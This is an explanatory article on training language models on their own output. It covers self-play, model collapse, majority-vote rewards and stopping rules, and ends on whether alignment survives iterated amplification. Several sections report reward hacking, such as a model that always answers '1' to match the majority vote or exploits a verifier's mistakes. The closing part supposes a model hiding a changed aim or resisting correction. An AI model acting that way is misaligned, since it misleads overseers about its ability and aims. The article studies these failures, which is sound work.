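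### What "zero data" leaves out

Other researchers are trying to extend self-play without adding such material. G-Zero (May 2026), which shares several developers with R-Zero, applies it to open-ended generation, where there is no final answer to run or count. Rewards for such tasks have to come from models. Chen and colleagues describe two approaches. In one, a model learns to evaluate other evaluations. In the other, the reward depends on how far predictions shift between models. They consider both far less reliable than running code.

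"Zero data" in these systems' names means that nobody supplies practice questions. The starting model has still learned from an enormous amount of human text, which affects the results. Zhao and colleagues put two versions of Qwen2.5-7B through the same self-play, and the coder version went from 3.6 points behind in maths to 0.7 points ahead. The difference came from the human-written code that Qwen's developers had chosen for the coder version's earlier training. Absolute Zero also relies on a Python interpreter, and R-Diverse on two other trained models that recognise repeated questions.

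Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the language models in these experiments have most of their knowledge before self-play begins, and self-play gives them more practice in using it. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that models degrade in fully closed loops, where they get no outside information, but that nobody has established how little outside information is enough to prevent this.

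## Model collapse: training on unselected model output

All the loops described so far improve the training data by splitting questions, selecting answers or keeping out bad tasks. Without such steps, each generation of a model only learns to imitate the previous generation's output. Variety and accuracy decline over the generations, which researchers call model collapse.

A model trained perfectly on unlimited samples of its own output would learn exactly the probabilities it already had. Any change must therefore come from imperfect sampling or training, and *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts every such change as forgetting by definition. Such a change can still be useful. The Apple team's code models improved after one round of training on unchecked programs, but the team had sampled those programs in a way that removed unlikely tokens. The imperfections add up over many generations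 of plain imitation.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues list three sources of error that lead to model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). First, a finite sample leaves out parts of the distribution it is drawn from. Second, a model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Third, training may not find the best fit. The first is enough to cause collapse on its own.

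### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the real data are numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance $\sigma_0^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean). The "model" consists of an estimated mean and variance. Each generation draws $n$ numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to those numbers alone. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which makes the sample as probable as possible, is

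$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

This is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean $\bar{x}$ lies closer to the sampled numbers than the curve's true mean does. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ each time, so after $t$ generations

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, each generation loses 1% on average. About 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500.

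Dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant across generations, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. Suppose each generation is equally likely to raise the variance by half or cut it by half. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall together leave 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of the original variance. In the long run, the variance therefore shrinks in nearly every chain of models, while in a few it grows large enough to keep the average constant.

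With $n = 100$, the median chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the unbiased variance estimate, and about 13% with the maximum-likelihood estimate. So the bias speeds up the collapse but doesn't cause it.

The mean wanders too, because each sample mean differs from the current mean by a random amount and these errors accumulate. With the unbiased estimate, the expected squared distance from the true mean after $t$ generations of $n$ samples each is $t/n$ times the original variance. The fitted curve ends up narrow and centred away from the true mean. Larger samples delay this but don't prevent it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the spread disappears over roughly $n$ generations, so with ten times as many samples it takes about ten times as long.

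### Why rare cases vanish first

A similar calculation works for words. Suppose each generation writes 10,000 words and the next model copies their frequencies exactly. A word with a probability of 0.01% appears once on average, but has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it can never come back.

| Share of the original text | Expected count | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
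|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 1% | 100 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

A word with a count of 10 has about the same chance of disappearing within 100 generations as a word with a count of 1 has within 10. Suresh and colleagues likewise found that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to its count in the original text. If the chain runs long enough, only one word is left.

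Neural networks don't exactly copy the word frequencies in their training data. They can give some probability to a word they haven't seen in a particular context, which may slow the loss of rare words. But people often generate text at a low temperature, which makes rare words even rarer.

Losing rare cases also reduces the benefit of more data. Larger datasets normally help partly because they include rarer cases. If a generator never produces cases below a certain frequency, a model can't learn about them from more of the generator's text. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) therefore treats collapse as a change in scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models improve with more data and computation.

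### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the original training text. These continuations became the training set for the next model, and the process continued to generation 9. The researchers ran the experiment five times.

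OPT-125m started with a perplexity of 115 on real test text, and fine-tuning on real text lowered it to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Later models trained only on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher than that. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also received a random 10% of the original text and trained for ten passes instead of five, and the increase in perplexity was minor.

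The models' responses to a passage about medieval church towers show the decline. The first model wrote about church architecture, with some muddled dates. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Overall, later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some text that the original would almost never have produced. Discouraging repeated phrases made the models worse, roughly doubling their perplexity.

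The experiment shows that the effect occurs in language models, but the size of the loss would probably differ in other systems. The researchers generated text by beam search, which tracks several continuations and keeps the most probable ones. This removes rare text beyond what finite sampling already loses. However, starting every continuation from a real passage may have made the loss smaller.

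### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments discard the old data with each generation. In practice, training sets tend to grow. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Gerstgrasser's team therefore compared two methods, replacing the data in each generation and adding the new text to everything collected before.

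They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. In each generation, they trained a freshly initialised model on a new set of stories generated by the previous model. Test loss rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they kept the old stories as well. This held for every model size and both sampling temperatures, although loss under replacement rose faster at the lower temperature.

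The accumulating models also had more training data, which could have explained the difference. But when the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of new ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data is what helped. That data didn't have to come from people, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories.

Accumulation also kept test loss roughly constant for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. It worked less well for variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of faces. Their error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

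Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. The real data follow $y = x \cdot w^* + \epsilon$, where $w^*$ is the true relationship and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The first model estimates $w^*$ from a batch of real data. Each later batch takes its $y$ values from the latest model, with fresh noise. If every batch uses the same inputs, fitting a new batch adds an independent error of the same expected size as the first. Under replacement, the expected squared error after $i$ fits is therefore $i$ times the first model's. Under accumulation, the newest batch is only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise moves the fit only $1/i$ as far and adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The total can never exceed

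$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first model's error. A third option is to replace the old data with $i$ times as much new data from the latest model. Each step then adds $1/i$, and the total keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The table gives the errors as multiples of the first model's error, with real data for comparison.

| Number of fits | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate | Same amount of real data as in "accumulate" |
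|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

### Errors that more data cannot remove

The last column shows that a hundred batches of real data would cut the error to a hundredth of its original size, whereas accumulating one real batch and 99 synthetic ones leaves it larger than it was at the start.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, concentrate on this problem. They consider a training set that grows without limit while a fixed share $p$ of it is synthetic, meaning that it comes from a distribution that differs from the real one. For linear regression, they show that the test error is approximately

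$$E_{\text{test}} \simeq B + V + \zeta, \qquad \zeta \simeq p^2\, \mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$$

$B$ and $V$ are the usual errors of regression, which more data can reduce. The formula for $\zeta$ applies when there are far more data points than model inputs. In it, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$ measures how much the synthetic relationship differs from the real one. More data doesn't reduce $\zeta$ unless the synthetic share also goes to zero.

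Suppose the real relationship is $y = 2x$, the synthetic data follow $y = 3x$, and 10% of the data are synthetic. With unlimited data, the model learns a slope of 2.1, because the best fit is a weighted average of the two slopes. Giving the synthetic examples less weight has the same effect as including fewer of them, so the error remains as long as their weight is above zero.

Dohmatob and colleagues write that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that a model stops improving with more data. It may stop at a very small error. In the example, 1% synthetic data gives a slope of 2.01, with a squared error of one ten-thousandth of the squared difference between the two slopes. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives their 1% figure as 0.1%, but the exact number matters little because the formula has no threshold.

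The two papers are compatible because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it in their theory for an error that grows without limit, which accumulation prevents. Dohmatob and colleagues use it for an error that stops falling, which can still happen with accumulation.

Larger models are not necessarily more resistant to collapse. In a simplified model of neural networks, Dohmatob and colleagues found that poor synthetic data harmed larger networks more until the number of parameters exceeded the number of training examples. Beyond that point, greater size could reduce the harm but not eliminate it. They report that experiments with small image networks and GPT-2 support the theory.

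### How much synthetic data to use

Synthetic data can improve a model if fresh real data keep arriving and the generator is only imprecise. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites a remedy known as golden-ratio weighting, and a simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose a model estimates a single average. Each generation receives equally large batches of real and synthetic data, gives the real batch a weight $w$ and the synthetic batch $1 - w$. If sampling adds an error with variance 1 to each batch, the variance $V$ of the estimate settles where

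$$V = w^2 + (1-w)^2(V + 1)$$

Using only the real batch ($w = 1$) gives $V = 1$, and equal weights give about 0.67. The error is lowest at $w \approx 0.618$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which gives $V \approx 0.618$. At that weight, adding synthetic data cuts the error by 38% because the previous model retains information from earlier real batches that the developer no longer has.

This is consistent with *Strong Model Collapse*. Here the synthetic data are wrong only because earlier samples were finite, and larger batches shrink that error. In the slope example, no mixing ratio above zero removes the generator's systematic error. A developer therefore has to know which kind of error the generator makes before choosing a ratio. Verification can deal with systematic errors more directly, since a good verifier removes wrong examples instead of diluting them.

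### Zenil's argument that self-training needs outside input

Hector Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argues for a more general limit. In his analysis, the next model trains on the mixture

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1 - \alpha_t) Q_t$$

where $P$ is the real distribution, $Q_t$ is the current model's output and $\alpha_t$ is the share of fresh outside data. Without outside data, finite sampling reduces the variety of the model's output, as in the word example. And as $\alpha_t$ approaches zero, the model's mean begins to drift:

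$$\mu_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha_t)\mu_t + \alpha_t \mu_P + \xi_t$$

Here $\mu_P$ is the true mean and $\xi_t$ is the random error from one round of training. If these errors are independent with a variance of 1, the variance of the model's mean levels off at about 5.3 with 10% outside data and about 50 with 1%. With no outside data, it grows without limit. Zenil concludes that outside data is "a permanent necessity" and that a model can't improve indefinitely by training on its own output.

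He thinks using several models doesn't avoid the problem, because the models converge and keep the mistakes they share. This convergence could also happen by accident when developers train on web pages written by other companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines this situation.

Zenil also relies on the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing observations can't add information about whatever produced them.

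These results describe plain imitation well, but their assumptions limit how far they apply. Error doesn't necessarily keep growing as the share of real data falls. In linear regression on accumulated data, that share falls to 1% by the hundredth fit and continues towards zero, but the error stays bounded. Zenil's equation doesn't cover accumulation, because in it the model trains only on fresh real data and the latest model's output, and the random error doesn't shrink as old data accumulate.

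Loops that run code or check proofs differ more fundamentally, because the verifier changes the training data. If the check is perfect, as it nearly is for a formal proof, all of the new data are correct, even without fresh examples from $P$. Zenil's paper exempts systems whose correct answers come from "a formal, executable environment", which covers AlphaGo Zero's games and programs that Python can run.

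For everything else, he argues that a learned verifier would collapse in the same way as the model. That follows if the verifier also trains on the loop's output. A fixed verifier wouldn't collapse, although the model may learn to exploit its mistakes. He also suggests that a verifier has to be perfect, but a model can keep improving as long as the verifier's mistakes are random rather than consistent.

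When a question has one correct answer, training is supposed to reduce variety. A model that always gives the right answer to a sum has less varied output than one that spreads its probability over five answers. The same loss of variety would be harmful in a model that writes stories or suggests research ideas.

The data-processing inequality also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to produce an output. Running a program adds no information in the theorem's sense, because the program and its input already determine the output, but a model that couldn't predict the output can still learn from it.

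A later version of Zenil's paper is closer to this position. It states that exact self-training leaves a model unchanged and that training on finite samples "may drift or lose diversity". It also counts performance tests, proof checkers, experiments and formal games as outside input, so the input doesn't have to be human text. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, a popular account of the argument, omits that qualification and concludes that models need a constant supply of human-generated data.

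The later version includes a small experiment. A program tried to work out which of 11,250 simple rules had generated a sequence of zeros and ones, starting from eight known digits. It added one digit in each of 14 rounds and then predicted the next 64.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Found the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
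| The true value where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases, the program's chosen rule agreed perfectly with the digits it had accepted, so this agreement couldn't show that the first version wasn't learning. Zenil calls the source of the true digits a verifier, but it supplied new facts instead of judging the program's answers. The experiment therefore supports adding outside evidence more directly than it supports filtering a model's own output.

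Even a perfect verifier doesn't protect rare correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by one valid method 95% of the time and by another 5%. If the developer keeps ten correct solutions, there is a 60% chance that none uses the rarer method. Over several rounds, correct methods can disappear just as rare words do, even though every solution in the training data passes the check. Keeping correct solutions from earlier rounds should slow this down.

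## Checking a running loop: wrong rewards, over-training and when to stop

A loop that selects its training data can avoid the steady decline that comes from plain imitation, but it can still leave a model worse than at the start. Sometimes the model learns to earn the reward without being right. Even with a sound reward, training can go on too long, or improve the score a developer tracks while weakening abilities that nobody is measuring. These failures look different in the training records, and some don't show up in the score the loop optimizes.

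### When agreement replaces correctness

Majority voting is a convenient reward because it needs no answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program treated the most common final answer to each problem as correct, then gave a reward of 1 to every solution that matched it and 0 to the rest.

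At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. With each of the three training sets, accuracy on competition problems outside the training data roughly doubled at its peak. But on DAPO, the hardest set, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy from training on the correct answers kept rising slowly. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1.

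A model that always answers 1 earns a perfect score because every solution matches the majority. Pu and colleagues saw the same shortcut when they rewarded agreement without a data gate. If a model tries to solve the problems, its solutions might match the majority answer 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7. Without the shortcut, it can raise that reward only by becoming more reliable at mathematics, which is much harder to learn than always answering 1.

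A majority vote is reliable only while wrong answers are scattered. Training on agreement makes them less scattered because it also rewards wrong answers when they agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

The proof makes the early success look puzzling, because voting that only reinforces what the model already prefers shouldn't correct a wrong majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the success by looking at a whole batch of problems. Each training step adds up the changes computed from every problem in the batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's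 output on that problem, so the other problems largely determine whether the model improves on it.

Correct labels tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while wrong votes on unrelated problems push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times one push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are random. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

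They also deliberately flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, and the average update still pointed in the same direction as with the original labels, within the margin of error. They then flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The cosine between the updates from the original and flipped labels, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, fell to 0.29. With about 30% flipped by the rule, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from correct answers.

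Always answering 1 is the same mistake on every problem, so it doesn't cancel out. This probably explains why a reward can work for hundreds of steps and then fail, although Wilson and colleagues analysed only 20 steps of training on one model. Over those 20 steps, the errors from successive steps were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

### What the collapse looks like

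In the DAPO run, the model's reward jumped just as its accuracy on outside problems fell. Its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its probabilities have moved, rose sharply at the same time. Shafayat and colleagues had included a small penalty for this movement, but it didn't prevent the collapse. A sudden rise in a reward the model assigns itself is therefore a reason to stop and read some outputs.

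Tests on other subjects may miss a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after a majority-vote collapse in mathematics and found similar scores on programming and general knowledge. Most of the models' written reasoning stayed orderly, but they had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the answer box, which the maths grading program reads and the other tests didn't use.

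The risk depends on the model and the problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), long training on majority votes eventually caused failures in every model except one specialised in mathematics. When the reward was the model's own confidence, every model eventually failed, and the maths specialist collapsed after about 200 steps. The DAPO run shows that a maths specialist can also fail on some datasets.

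Shafayat and colleagues tried to delay the collapse by training on two versions of the easiest third of DAPO. One version chose problems by how strongly the untrained model's answers agreed, which requires no answer key. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data. However, the reward soon settled at about 0.9, leaving little to learn, and they expect that a collapse could still happen with more training.

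They also used the original model's votes as labels and never updated them. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only on problems where the original model voted for 1. Keeping the labels fixed made training stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating them. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the improvement that correct labels would have given. Fixed labels also preserve the original model's mistakes, so they are more useful for limiting damage than for correcting it.

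*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which is meant to intervene before a wrong majority answer becomes entrenched. The paper notes that the reward in such systems still comes from the model's own answers.

### Over-training on a sound reward

A reward based on running code is much harder to earn with a wrong answer, but it doesn't guarantee steady progress. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) at Meta trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming, using a program to test each solution. In one 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell to near zero by the end, even though the problems and the reward stayed the same throughout.

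The reward fell along with the model's ability, so the model hadn't learned to fool the tests. Lin thinks early training made useful behaviour more frequent, and later training narrowed the model around patterns that had earned rewards before but broke easily. That is plausible, but this single run doesn't establish the cause or show how often such a complete collapse occurs.

Penalising movement away from a reference model didn't help. Lin tested training with no penalty, a fixed penalty and a gradually increasing one, each over three linked runs of 50 steps. Final pass@1 was 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, compared with 7%, 10% and 8% with the fixed penalty and 0%, 6% and 0% with the increasing one. Every run had peaked at 94% or more. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new run to the damaged model left by the previous one.

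The main experiment trained the model in ten consecutive campaigns. In the plain version, each campaign ran for 20 steps and started from the model that the previous one ended with. In the early-stopping version, each campaign started from the previous campaign's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and ran for three steps more than the previous campaign had needed to reach its peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20.

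Lin also changed the training algorithm. The plain method, REINFORCE, makes each successful attempt more likely and ignores failed ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of the algorithms mentioned earlier that subtract the average score of all attempts at the same problem. Wilson and colleagues write the score for attempt $j$ at problem $i$ as

$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i}{s_i}$$

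where $r_{ij}$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}_i$ is the average reward for that problem and $s_i$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. (Some versions leave out the division.) In the earlier example of two successes in eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the division turns the scores of +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58.

GRPO also changes how much weight each problem gets. With 16 attempts per problem, REINFORCE gives a total weight of 15 to the successes on a problem the model solves 15 times, and a weight of 1 to the success on a problem it solves once. With the formula above, GRPO gives the successes on each problem a total weight of 3.9. The model therefore gets relatively less reinforcement for problems it already solves reliably.

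| Method, 7B model | Average pass@1 after ten campaigns | 95% interval | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the plain method's result, but the samples are small and the intervals overlap. The untrained model scored 25%, so none of the averages shows a gain over not training. On a different set of held-out Python problems, models trained with the plain method for five campaigns averaged 41.5%, so it is hard to say how much ability they had lost.

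With GRPO, pass@1 fell by an average of 16.5 points from its peak to the end of a campaign, almost as much as the 17.6 points with REINFORCE. But GRPO's final models held up better from one campaign to the next. Adding early stopping to GRPO improved two chains by 2.7 and 3.7 points over matching chains without it. The third chain reached 35% during its last campaign and ended at 0%.

Part of the 17-point gap may come from measurement noise. Suppose a model's true pass rate stays at 25% for 20 steps, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest of the 20 measurements will be about 9 points above the true rate, which looks like a peak followed by a decline. Noise can't plausibly explain a fall from 81% to near zero, but it matters for smaller drops and for any rule that keeps the checkpoint with the highest score.

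Lin also restarted training for 20 steps from checkpoints of the 200-step run. The model from step 50 ended at 81%, and the one from step 150 ended at 0%. However, their average scores over those 20 steps were 27% and 24%, so the final scores exaggerate the difference. Saving the good checkpoint is worthwhile, but one high score isn't enough to identify it.

### When the target score hides a loss

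In the cases so far, a test on held-out problems of the same kind would have revealed the collapse. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) use the term "self-improvement reversal" for a less visible failure, in which accuracy on the target benchmark rises while other abilities decline.

The experiments covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on everyday reasoning, two levels of mathematics, and programming. After an initial round of training on reference solutions, each model wrote 50 solutions per problem, and a program compared their answers with the known ones. One version of the loop trained the model on the correct solutions. A second used pairs of solutions to train it to prefer the correct one over the incorrect one, and a third alternated between the two methods.

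All three versions raised pass@1, though the gains levelled off or slightly reversed after four or five rounds. On grade-school maths, training on its correct solutions raised Llama-2-7B's score from 41.6% to 53.9%, and the alternating method raised Mistral-7B's from 61.8% to 72.8%. But the models' solutions became less varied, and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Losing variety can be harmless, but worse performance on unfamiliar problems is more concerning because it suggests that the model has adapted to the benchmark rather than become better at reasoning. Variety also helps if the loop will continue, because different methods give the model more ways to reach its first correct solution to a harder problem.

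### What to measure in each round

The most important measurement is accuracy on held-out tasks whose answers come from outside the loop. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to find a good stopping point. Performance on their other test sets peaked at almost the same step. Some of the held-out tasks should use the same answer format as training, because a majority-vote collapse shows up there, and others should be unfamiliar, to catch the losses that Wu and colleagues found. If the real tasks have no known answers, a developer can test on smaller tasks that do, but this gives weaker evidence.

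Yang and colleagues propose automating evaluation too, with continuous monitoring of the loop, because fixed tests soon go out of date and human evaluation can't keep up. A model could write new test problems, but if it also supplies all the answers, the test may have the same fault as the reward.

Pass@k at a large k shows whether the model can still solve the problems it used to. It's best to take more than k samples and average over every possible group of k. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate is

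$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 3 of 64 sampled solutions are correct, the estimated pass@16 is 58%. Using only the first 16 samples would give either 0% or 100%, depending on whether they include a correct solution. For problems with easily guessed answers, someone also needs to check the reasoning in a few of the solutions with correct answers.

Variety has to be measured separately. One measure is the average number of different correct methods per problem, which fell in R-Zero as its accuracy declined. A simpler one, which requires no answer key, is the share of different problems that receive the same final answer. If 4% of the answers are 1 before training and 30% are 1 a few hundred steps later, something has gone wrong.

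A fair comparison also gives the untrained model the same amount of computation. On 500 competition problems, Wilson and colleagues found that training on majority votes improved single answers by 23.7 percentage points, but improved a vote over 64 answers by only 2.6. Voting with the untrained model would therefore have given most of the gain. Training on correct answers improved the 64-answer vote by 9.9 points, so the better labels added something that voting alone couldn't.

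### Choosing the stopping rule in advance

The developer needs to save checkpoints often. In Lin's plain chains, on average, 78% of the fall from peak to end came in a single step, though noise may inflate this figure too. A developer who saves only the final model can't go back to an earlier one, even if the warning is clear.

Developers should set the stopping rule before training starts. Otherwise, they may be tempted to explain away a bad round or switch to whichever measurement still looks good. The rule should specify the measurements, the size of drop that counts, the number of bad rounds before training ends, and which checkpoint to keep. If training stops after a decline, the latest checkpoint will be one that the decline has already damaged.

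Lin's results also show why a developer shouldn't report the same score they used to choose a checkpoint. A rule that stopped after three successive declines, applied afterwards to the records of the plain chains, would have kept peaks averaging 34.2%. When Lin ran a related early-stopping rule in real training, the chains ended at 22.2%. The rules weren't identical, but the highest of many noisy scores is likely to overstate performance. A second set of problems, used only once, gives a fairer estimate. Repeating the whole loop with different random seeds shows whether the result was luck.

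### Which round to keep: an invented example

Suppose a developer trains a maths model by majority vote and tests it after every round on 500 held-out problems, with 64 samples each. The developer also has a set of unfamiliar problems. The numbers here are invented.

| Round | Average reward in training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Correct methods per problem | Pass@1 on unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
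| 0 (untrained) | 0.52 | 40% | 82% | 3.1 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 47% | 83% | 3.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 52% | 82% | 2.8 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 55% | 81% | 2.5 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 57% | 76% | 1.9 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 56% | 70% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 21% | 24% | 1.0 | 9% |

Before training, the developer decides that a round qualifies only if its pass@64 is at most 3 points below the untrained model's and its accuracy on unfamiliar problems is at most 2 points below the best so far. Training stops after two rounds in a row fail to qualify. The developer then keeps the model from the qualifying round with the highest pass@1.

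Rounds 4 and 5 both fail, so training stops after round 5 and the developer keeps the model from round 3. Round 6 shows what would have happened without the stopping rule. The training reward would not have helped the developer decide when to stop, because it rises in every round and is highest when the model is nearly useless.

Round 4 has the highest pass@1, but its lead over round 3 is only 2 points, which could be chance. Its pass@64 is 6 points below the untrained model's, so it fails in all 64 attempts on 30 more of the 500 problems. Another round of training would have no correct solutions to reinforce on problems like those. Round 4's accuracy on unfamiliar problems is also 4 points below round 3's. A developer who wanted only single answers to familiar problems, and planned no more training, could reasonably have chosen a rule that kept round 4.

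The developer then compares round 3 with the untrained model at equal computation. Suppose a vote over 16 answers scores 53% with the untrained model and 58% with round 3. The gain is then 5 points, compared with 15 points when each model is called once. Round 3 is still worth keeping, because one call now scores 55%, slightly better than 16 calls did before. Finally, the developer tests round 3 once on problems that weren't used to choose it, where it will probably score a little below 55%.

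## Whether the overseer's intentions survive repeated rounds

A developer can tell that the model from round 3 is better at mathematics than the model from round 5 because the test problems have known answers, but no comparable test shows whether a model still tries to do what its overseer wants. A model that has picked up a different aim could give the same answers as before on every question people can check. The safety case for iterated amplification therefore depends heavily on an argument about the training procedure, and most of the dispute is about whether that argument is sound.

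### The inductive argument

The argument works like a proof by induction. Start with an aligned model. Suppose that a person working with copies of an aligned model always forms an aligned system, and that a model trained to imitate an aligned system is always aligned. Then every later model is aligned too, however capable it becomes:

$$X_n \text{ aligned} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n) \text{ aligned} \;\Rightarrow\; X_{n+1} \text{ aligned}$$

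In 2018 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra set out three conditions for this to work, which she considered necessary but probably not sufficient:

1. Distillation preserves alignment. The new model keeps everything important that the overseer values and gains no harmful aims.
2. Amplification preserves alignment. A person can call an aligned model many times without the combination pursuing something harmful.
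3. At least some people can keep improving their abilities this way without limit, given enough time, memory and assistants.

Ajeya Cotra explains the method with the example of a personal assistant. If developers train a model to maximise a user's long-run satisfaction, it could become much better than any human assistant, but it would maximise a measure that only roughly matches what the user wants. If they train it to copy a human assistant, it would be much safer but no better than the human. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, hopes to avoid this trade-off. The first model handles emails and schedules about as well as a person, but it is faster and can run in many copies. A person gives one copy the client's meetings, another the lunch order and another the budget, and the next model learns to do the work of the whole group. The process then repeats with the new model.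 If imitation were perfect, each person consulted two copies and the starting model contributed nothing, the tenth model would be imitating a tree of 1,023 people.

Christiano adds that developers would never have to align a very capable system from scratch. Before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, he argues, they can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it to supervise the next. Training changes a network in small steps, so its ability should rise almost continuously, and the gap between the best trusted system and the one in training can stay small. The overseer can also use many copies of the trusted system, so it should be stronger than the model it supervises.

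Small failures could still add up. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, alignment would survive 20 rounds about 82% of the time and 50 rounds about 60% of the time. Christiano's answer is to aim for corrigibility, which means that each model tries to be helpful and keep the user in control. This goal is meant to tolerate more error than copying a person's values exactly. A model with slightly wrong values might resist correction, but a slightly less corrigible model should still accept it, so people can repair the fault in a later round. However, nobody has established that corrigibility tolerates errors better than values do.

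Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected that "preserving alignment" is not well defined, because most systems are aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends messages. Suppose $X_n$ works on tasks $T_n$ and can choose among policies $P_n$. A developer might establish that $X_{n+1}$ is also safe on $T_n$ with $P_n$. But the induction requires $X_{n+1}$ to be safe on the harder tasks $T_{n+1}$, with the wider set of policies $P_{n+1}$. The copies also need context to know what is acceptable. A copy that drives someone to a meeting may have to decide whether to run over a pigeon, and the right decision depends on whether the bird is an ordinary city pigeon or the last of its species.

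### How exact the imitation has to be

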